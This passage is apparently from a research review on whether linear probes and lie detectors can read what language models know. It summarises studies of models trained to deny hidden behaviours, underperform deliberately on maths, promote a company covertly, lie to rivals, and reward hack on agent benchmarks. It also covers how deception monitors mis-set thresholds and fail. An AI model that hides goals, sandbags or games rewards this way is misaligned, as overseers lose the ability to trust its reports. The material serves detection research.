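An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. If D were 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, an effect of 0.77 would mean the intervention had raised D for false statements from −0.4 to 0.37.

| Text used to fit the probe | Fitting method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
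|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
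| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, even though the probes' directions came from statements about quite different subjects. Difference in means usually had a larger effect than logistic regression, especially in the smaller model, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

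Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and a second feature, unrelated to truth, adds a varying multiple of (1, 1) to each activation. The second feature averages out, so the difference in means is (2, 0). A classifier separates the statements better with w = (1, −1), because the second feature then cancels out of the score, even though true and false statements differ on average only along (1, 0).

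They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For logistic regression in this example, the added vector is (1, −1), which moves the first entry by 1 instead of 2. If later layers read truth from the first entry, this push is half as strong as it should be. Under this scaling, the logistic-regression push is never longer than the difference between the averages, so smaller pushes may explain part of its disadvantage in the experiment.

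The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. Marks and Tegmark fitted those probes to text with no factual content, in which the final word was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. The probes were generally poor at recognising truth, and worse than chance on some datasets. Yet adding the difference-in-means direction had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements in both models. For the Spanish words, truth and the probability of the text correlated at 0.95, so some of the apparent control over truth may be control over how plausible the text seems.

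When they added statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to the probe's training data, the probe became better at classifying the Spanish statements, but its difference-in-means direction had less causal effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, falling from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Someone choosing a probe by its accuracy could therefore pick one that has less effect on the model's answers.

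Using a truth direction could plausibly help a language model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so working out whether earlier statements were true helped to predict later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

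### Readable properties that the model doesn't need

Most evidence that models can leave information unused even when a probe can read it comes from studies of grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because another probe can often find the property along a different direction. So they fitted a probe, removed its directions, fitted another to what was left, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

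Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows four of their six properties. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This accuracy is so high because its input included the word it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
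|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting words. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing those slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt prediction, although six properties are too few to establish much.

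Elazar and colleagues point out that the phrase boundaries may still have been useful at an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries did lower accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, so the result depends somewhat on the task. An intervention at a given layer tests whether the model uses the information from that layer onward, for one kind of output.

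Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data instead of the activations. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with it. Probes on one network trained on this version still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Results were nearly as close for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

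Most of this information came from the networks' initial, pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, the accuracy of a probe for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on a network trained with the full dataset. The networks were small and predate today's language models, but the result gives reason to doubt that a property is part of a model's reasoning just because a probe can read it.

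This result is less of a problem for the two-step proposal, and may even help it, because it shows that information from earlier training can survive training on a task that doesn't require it. It doesn't settle whether the probe is trustworthy.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention is informative only if it changes the intended feature and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that removing a concept can fail this requirement even when the concept has its own entries in the activations and those entries alone allow perfect classification. If another feature correlates with the concept on the examples nearest the probe's boundary, an ordinary training method will give that feature some weight too, because this widens the gap between the classes.

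In the removal worked out above, suppose the first entry records untidiness, the second records a flaw, and the model's answer uses only the second. A probe for untidiness should have the direction (1, 0), but it has learned (2, 1) because untidy programs are often flawed. Removing that direction from an untidy, flawed program changes its activation from (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4). The flaw entry is now negative, so the model classifies the program as sound. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had been relying on untidiness.

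Repeating the removal can't fix this, and each further step tends to shrink the activations until, in the extreme, nothing is left. Kumar and colleagues make this criticism of amnesic probing specifically. The control with random directions doesn't address it, because random directions aren't especially likely to overlap with features the task needs. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the removed property and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction for most properties, so the collateral damage for those was probably limited.

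An intervention along a single direction can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a route a dormant parallel pathway. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is +1 for flawed programs and −1 for sound ones, but later layers don't use it. A second entry is 0 for every real program, but would make the model answer "flawed" if it were positive. A probe along (1, 1) classifies every program correctly because of the first entry.

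Suppose a sound program has activation (−1, 0) and a flawed one has (1, 0). Changing the sound program's activation only along (1, 1), to match the flawed program's position in that direction, adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second entry is now positive, so the model answers "flawed", as if the probe had found the feature behind its verdicts. Copying over the flawed program's whole activation would not have changed the answer, because the second entry would have stayed at 0. Comparing a change along one direction with a full swap is therefore a useful check. Makelov and colleagues conclude that such interventions need further evidence to support them, not that they are worthless.

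Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured these problems on BERT. The model had to choose the right verb form in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the number of the subject ("boy") matters and the number of the nearer noun ("keys") doesn't. After each intervention on the subject's number, separately trained probes checked the activations. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the subject's number. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from its use with control tasks, is how well the intervention left the other noun's number alone. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

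R = 2CS / (C + S)

| Intervention on the final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear push to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear push to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal by a second linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 is poor. For a property with two values, it means that the checking probe still assigned about 83% probability to one value or the other, on average, instead of 50%. The linear push used the same classifiers as repeated projection, so the classifiers weren't the problem. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. Every ordinary English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so activations edited to remove number don't correspond to any real input.

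The same would apply to a program that is neither flawed nor sound. Pushing activations from "flawed" to "sound" therefore looks like a better test for the code audits than deleting the direction. But no method was reliable at every layer. The linear push scored best only in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, and nonlinear methods did better in the earlier ones. The scores also depend on probes to check the interventions, so they could miss changes to properties that nobody probed for.

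### Answers that bypass the truth direction

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) reported a case in which truth directions seemed to contribute very little to the answer. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the truth probes marked as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it.

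Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. It should have undone most of the effect if the persona worked by changing what the model represented as true. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used low-rank adapters.

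So the persona apparently changed the probe's reading and the model's answer through largely separate mechanisms. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident that the effect occurs across these models but less certain about the mechanism. That uncertainty seems right, given how incomplete removal was in Canby and colleagues' experiments. The model may have kept a second copy of the same information, or a nonlinear version of it.

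The persona may also have changed the direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that models' directions for traits such as assertiveness differed between personas. The study didn't cover truth, but if the same holds there, removing a direction fitted to the ordinary assistant could leave much of the scholar's truth direction in place. Refitting the truth directions while the model plays the scholar, and removing those, would test this.

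Ghosh's result and Marks and Tegmark's could also both be true of one model. Marks and Tegmark found that pushing activations along a direction changed the answers, while Ghosh found that removing directions had little effect on them. Their settings differed too, since a model's answers are more likely to depend on what it represents as true when it is asked to label a plain statement than when it is asked to speak as somebody else.

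For the code audits, the more troubling half of the result is that the probes' readings followed the persona at all. Training a model on 10,000 hurried ratings may resemble asking it to play a hurried reviewer. If the truth direction shifts in the same way, the probe could reflect what such a reviewer believes. One way to check is to borrow the design of *When role playing do models believe what they say* (2026), which compares statements that a historical figure would have believed with statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected, all of them false by today's knowledge. The equivalent test would compare flawed programs that reviewers tend to approve with similarly flawed programs that they tend to reject. A probe that reads safety should score both groups alike.

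### Whether a reading has to be a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that causal use is part of what makes a representation count as a belief. They propose four criteria:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and gives the same reading when a sentence is reworded.
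- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

All four criteria are matters of degree. The argument for the use criterion is that beliefs guide action, in both everyday psychology and decision theory. Herrmann and Levinstein see little point in describing a model's true representations as beliefs if they don't contribute to its success.

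One of their examples shows what a good test would look like. A model reads that it is raining and that it could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief, because the change affected a decision and not just an answer about umbrellas.

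Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads is much harder in general. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them both benefit from true beliefs, but they write different things. Without knowing a model's goal, researchers can't say in advance how changing what the probe reads should change the model's output.

Coherence is easier to test, even for programs that nobody can audit, because one can check whether a probe gives opposite readings to "this program is safe" and "this program is not safe" without knowing which is correct. But coherence alone can't identify a belief. Contrast-consistent search rewards a form of coherence, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it could learn to detect a random word in the prompt.

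Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation at all, but they look for one because researchers have limited evidence from a language model's behaviour and complete access to its internals. The tests that Slocum and colleagues used to judge how deeply a model believed implanted facts don't require changing its activations.

One could also drop the requirement that the model use what the probe reads. A barometer doesn't cause storms, but its reading is still good evidence that one is coming. The developers want to know whether a program is flawed, and if a probe's readings are accurate, they can act on them even if the model never does. Much research on lie detection takes this approach in practice. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) judges detectors by their accuracy on models with verified hidden beliefs,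 not by whether the detected feature causes anything.

This reply seems right, though incomplete. If the flaw feature had controlled the model's verdict, the model would have said "flawed" and nobody would need a probe. Requiring the direction to drive the verdict would therefore exclude the cases the proposal is meant for, in which the model's latent knowledge doesn't determine its answer.

But a barometer is trustworthy because people understand why air pressure falls before a storm and have checked barometers against many storms. Nobody can check a probe this way on programs that nobody can audit. Evidence that the model uses what the probe reads would partly make up for that. If the model relies on a feature to predict what code does, and it predicts well on unfamiliar programs, then the feature is probably accurate on those programs too. An unused by-product of training could stop tracking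 flaws on unfamiliar code without hurting the model's performance, so nothing would reveal the failure. Use is therefore better treated as evidence that a probe will keep working than as a requirement.

The test should then cover tasks where knowing about the flaw would help, as well as the model's verdict. Researchers could push the model's activations towards "sound" while it reads a flawed program, and see whether it gets worse at writing a patch or at predicting what happens if someone swaps the file. They shouldn't assume that a push will affect one kind of output in the same way as another. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same pushes while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed what the models said about themselves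 were largely separate from those that changed what they did.

### Testing a direction found after weak-label training

Nobody appears to have published an intervention on a truth direction fitted after weak-label training. Burns and colleagues reported that their probe was 78% accurate, but they didn't report the effect of adding or removing its direction. The experiments above used pretrained models, models with personas, or networks trained on correct labels for other purposes. We therefore don't know whether training on weak labels strengthens a feature that the model uses or one that it represents without using.

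With only 50 audits, a removal test would also be likely to mislead. In the earlier toy model, with averages of +1.5 and −1.5 along the truth coordinate, a difference-in-means direction fitted to n labels has an expected overlap with the true direction of roughly

cos²θ = a² / (a² + d/n) = 2.25 / (2.25 + 4,096/50) ≈ 0.027

where θ is the angle between the two, a is 1.5 and d is the number of coordinates. Removing the fitted direction would take away about 3% of the truth coordinate and leave the other 97%. The model's output would barely change even if it depended completely on that coordinate. With 100 effective dimensions instead of 4,096, removal would still leave 47%.

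Adding the direction would work better in one respect, because the difference in means contains, on average, the full distance of 3 along the truth coordinate, regardless of the number of labels. But with 50 labels and 4,096 dimensions, it also contains about 18 units of noise in other directions, which might disrupt the model badly. Adding vectors of the same length in random directions would show how much of any effect comes from disruption.

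Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on a task with known answers, where they can fit the direction to thousands of correct labels. They would train an open model on weak labels, fit one direction before training and one after, and push activations along each. If pushing along the second direction had a stronger effect on tasks that the weak labels never covered, that would suggest the training had made a feature that the model uses more prominent. If accuracy rose by six points but the causal effect didn't rise, the probe would have become better at reading something that influences the model's output no more than it did before.

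## Probes on models trained to say false things

A language model usually answers most ordinary test questions correctly, so a probe can do well just by reading the model's upcoming answer. Researchers can rule this out by training a model to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers they know. A probe that follows the model's output then fails wherever the output is false, and the researchers can check every reading against the correct answer. They couldn't check the readings this way if a real model wrongly approved programs too difficult to audit. Models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw are called model organisms, and this kind is therefore the hardest test available for a method of reading latent knowledge.

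### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces 12 datasets of two-choice questions. Each dataset has correct labels and a second set of labels that follows a rule for making plausible mistakes. For addition, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 57 + 21 = 88 and rejects 57 + 21 = 78. For capitals, it accepts a city as the capital if it is the largest in its region. For product reviews, it depends on whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words.

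The 96 "quirky" models came from training eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. Most of them are very small by today's standards. Each model learned to answer a question with the correct label when the prompt contained the name Alice and with the false rule's label when it contained the name Bob.

Mallen and colleagues then fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. In the version closest to the code audits, they fitted the probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Alice's easy questions stand in for the programs that specialists can audit, where the model's verdict is probably also right.

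| Probe fitted to | Probe tested on | Floor (AUROC) | Ceiling (AUROC) | Gap recovered by the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alice's questions | All of Bob's questions | 0.53 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice's easiest quarter | Bob's hardest quarter | 0.53 | 0.87 | 75% |

The floor comes from a probe that learned Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one that learned the correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best probe was a logistic regression that received the activations of both copies of a contrast pair. Its AUROC on Bob's hardest questions was 0.79. The share of the gap recovered between floor and ceiling varied by task, from 49% for subtraction to 92% for telling positive reviews from negative ones. On a few datasets the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap was too small for the percentages to mean much.

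Training the models to answer as Bob removed little information about the correct answers from their activations. A probe fitted with correct labels to Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 for the same kind of probe on Alice's. The remaining shortfall came from using easy, truthful examples to choose the probe's direction.

Low-rank adapters also preserved this transfer better than full fine-tuning. In a comparison that excluded the largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap with adapters and 69% with full fine-tuning. This is a modest reason to prefer an adapter for the first step of the two-step proposal.

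The experiment favoured the probes in several ways. Mallen and colleagues fitted each probe on up to 4,000 labelled examples, compared with 50 audits. The training and test questions were of the same kind. Fine-tuning had also taught each model to give correct answers when Alice's name was in the prompt, which may have made those answers unusually easy for a probe to detect.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's output should not be trusted, without labelling any untruthful examples. They collected the probes' scores at every layer into a vector x and measured how unusual it was compared with Alice's easy questions:

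distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average vector for those easy questions and Σ describes how the vectors' entries vary together. For the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Some of that separation may come from the name itself, because the AUROC was still about 0.9 for capitals, where the models answered almost the same way under both names.

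### Why middle layers transferred better

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could be tracking either. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's.

A plausible explanation is that the middle layers compute whether a statement is true before the later layers compute the answer that the name calls for. Near the end of the network, the coming answer is prominent in the activations, and a probe fitted to Alice's labels will pick it up. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer l for which

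AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

measuring AUROC on held-out questions of the same kind as the probe's training data. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. It needs no labels from untruthful prompts, so developers could use it in the code audits, although 50 labels would give noisy scores for each layer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a late-layer probe can fail almost completely. In its main experiment, reward-based training taught Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A final-layer probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. The same probe therefore predicted the false answer the model was trained to give rivals, which is always the opposite bit, with an AUROC of 1 −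 0.006 = 0.994.

A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at the same layer, and the ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. The task is easier than most, because the prompt states the bit and the activations may just hold a copy of it. Even so, a low score for a truth probe evidently doesn't show that the model has lost the information. This matters for the 78% that Burns and colleagues reported, because their probe read the last activations before the output, where there is the most risk of confusing the truth with the answer the model is about to give.

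Mallen and colleagues also tested whether their directions affected the output, by reflecting activations across their average along each direction. As in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, difference-in-means directions changed the answers much more than logistic-regression directions did. The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. This isn't surprising, since Bob's answers follow the false rule and need not depend on the truth.

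### Whether a false statement is a lie

Mallen and colleagues could check their probes against facts of arithmetic and geography. Much of the later research is about whether a model is lying, usually defined as saying something it believes to be false. Researchers then need to know what the model believes as well as what is true.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is much harder than most studies assume to tell whether a model believes its answer is false. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user has a certain name may have learned a reflex without any such belief, or it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right. The same doubts apply to models trained to answer wrongly when the name Bob appears in the prompt.

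Prompts can change beliefs too. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained that claim under questioning and dropped it only when they gave it strong evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. They conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie. By contrast, when a prompt gave Gemini an implausible role, such as a secret agent under the White House, it almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing.

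Testing a lie detector is circular because researchers need statements they know are lies. To get them, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. In practice, they can use only lies they can already identify by some other method.

Smith and colleagues object to using a model's written reasoning to label its lies, because a detector could succeed by recognising deception that the model has put into words. Suppose half of the lies leave a trace in the written reasoning, and a detector catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Researchers who keep only the lies with a trace will measure a 90% detection rate, although the detector catches 55% of all the lies. Fine-tuning a belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to check that the model holds the belief, as Slocum and colleagues did for their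 implanted facts.

The circularity is less serious for the code audits than for lie detection, because a successful attack shows that the code has a flaw whatever the model believes. It becomes an obstacle when developers want to interpret the probe's output as the model's belief, or when the hidden fact is about the model itself.

### Hidden beliefs verified in written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms, including the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The most common starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, posed another problem. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most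 2.5%.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, using seven hidden behaviours. One model treats every user as a woman, for example, and another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. All of them deny the behaviour when someone asks. To make each one, Cooney and colleagues:

1. wrote a prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers;
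2. recorded the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia;
3. had another language model make small corrections to the responses;
4. removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the result.

The researchers kept a denial as a test case only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because the training data included such reasoning, the model might have learned to write it without believing it, so they also tried tasks outside the training data. For instance, when a user asks for a sentence about themselves in French, the grammar can reveal which gender the model assumes. The older Qwen models made the intended assumption in 60% of such cases, and the newer ones in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are better evidence of belief than earlier model organisms provided, but they are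 not proof.

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built a set of about 5,000 responses to trivia questions from models prompted either to be honest or to lie. They included a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors on both kinds of lie, and the table covers the three that don't use the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

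| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

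The remaining detector was another language model that read the whole response, including the reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied. It reached 0.82 on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly an artefact, because they had selected lies with visible evidence in the reasoning, which is what the detector looks for.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. We don't know whether the same trend holds for trained lies, because all 13 model organisms are about the same size.

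Part of the drop in accuracy on trained lies comes from misplaced thresholds. If the scores of lies and honest statements formed two normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The did-you-lie probe came close to that, at 0.65, but the Apollo probe reached only 0.52. Its scores still contained information about which statements were lies, and a threshold set on ordinary chatbot replies wasted most of it. A few trusted labels from the setting where the probe will be used could correct the threshold, though this wouldn't raise the AUROC.

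### A correction and a benchmark

A threshold also explains much of the Apollo probe's earlier success. The probe, from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), was trained on pairs of prompts that tell a model to be honest or deceptive. It scores a reply by averaging its scores across the tokens. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

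When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. When they set the threshold as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-playing dataset.

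Pooling can mislead when replies differ in length. For example, 97 ordinary replies might have 500 tokens each and low scores, while three one-word replies have high scores. The short replies make up 3% of the replies but almost none of the tokens, so a threshold that flags 1% of tokens could flag all three, giving a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 1%. The correction doesn't affect how well the probe ranks replies, and the original AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 were very high. But a developer has to choose a threshold, and 73% is a much weaker result than 96%.

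*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested similar detectors on a wide range of prompted and trained lies, and found balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings. The trained lies came from models trained, for example, to conceal an assumption about the user's gender or to underperform when a prompt contained certain kinds of phrase.

Some of those failures may be due to faulty labels. In one setting, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help to build a bioweapon, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed with 34% of them in the lie examples and 13% in the honest examples. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this setting on Gemma 3 27B, which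 often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hiding little. *Liars' Bench* is therefore good evidence that existing detectors don't work reliably across settings, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

### Better probes on the same models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested new probes on seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and got much better results. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations, most of them written by other models, in which the text usually shows whether the last statement is false. For example, a model might give a wrong answer and then reply "yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange.

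The median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. Much of the improvement came from the more complex probe. Linear probes on one layer, trained on the same conversations, had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the best layer using the test cases, so 0.86 is probably a little high. The two studies also used different questions and different honest examples, so the comparison is rough.

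In that comparison, the activations came from text that still included the model's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a stricter test on the seven models and one of their own. They removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The median AUROC was 0.91 for the main probe and 0.90 for an average of linear probes on several layers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the main probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

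The model's own output detected lies about as well. Comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie produced a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies. Much of the information was available without a probe, as with the small model that Villuri and colleagues studied, even though these models had learned to deny their behaviour.

The maths model was the main exception, with an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an earlier turn of the conversation showed the model getting a maths question wrong on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe that it underperforms, so its denial may not be a lie. They may be right, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations also did worst on this case. But the same circularity arises here, because a poor score could mean either that the detector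 failed or that the model never held the belief.

Their own model organism promotes a fictional cloud company, but only when the prompt describes the user as a business customer. With that prompt, the probe separated the model's false denials of this goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model had no such goal, so the same denial was true, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The wording was the same in both cases, so the probe must have used something beyond the text of the denial. Because the goal depends on the prompt, an auditor who tests the model only as a free customer would miss it.

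Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, apparently because of how their developers trained them. On models with at least 9 billion parameters, every type of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is the most encouraging result for falsehoods that arise in real products, but the test was fairly easy. Another language model labelled the answers, and the study used only the 8% to 19% that it rated very clearly true or false. For some models, the truthful answers came from only a few questions, so the probes may have partly detected the subject of the question rather than the truth of the answer.

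### Reward hacking

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a summary of research by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a favourable result on a related problem. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended task, for example by copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. The researchers found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Their probes detected cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed, and worked well beyond the data they were trained on.

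The underlying direction is the difference in means computed from simple, artificial code examples. This is encouraging for the proposal, because such examples are easy to label correctly and the direction still responded to much more complicated behaviour. The labels also describe what the code does, so nobody had to establish what the model believed before fitting the direction.

The title's claim that models "know" is harder to support. Goodfire interpreted the direction by looking for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in images. These examples suggest that the direction represents cheating on a measure in general, including cheating by others. It might therefore also activate when a model reads about a hack or decides against one. Such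 false alarms would be tolerable in a monitor that picks out cases for review, but the activation would not show that the model judged its own work to be dishonest.

### Why the results disagree

| Test | How the falsehood arose | Source of the test labels | Data used to fit the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a false rule | Known facts | The same kind of question, answered truthfully | About 0.85 |
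| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | Instructions to lie | The model's answer to a neutral prompt | Instructed lies and honest statements on other subjects | 0.87–0.91 |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | Fine-tuning on a hidden behaviour and its denial | Written reasoning | Instructed lies and honest statements on other subjects | 0.75 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, the same models | Fine-tuning on a hidden behaviour and its denial | Written reasoning | 163,016 varied conversations | 0.94 |
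| Hollinsworth and colleagues, political answers | The developers' own training | Another model's judgement | 163,016 varied conversations | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |

The results disagree partly because the falsehoods differ in kind. Bob's errors concern sums and cities, while the lies that Cooney and colleagues trained their models to tell concern the model's own behaviour. To check whether this mattered, they instructed an unmodified model to hide an assumption about the user's gender. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 on trivia, which means that much of the probe's failure was not caused by fine-tuning.

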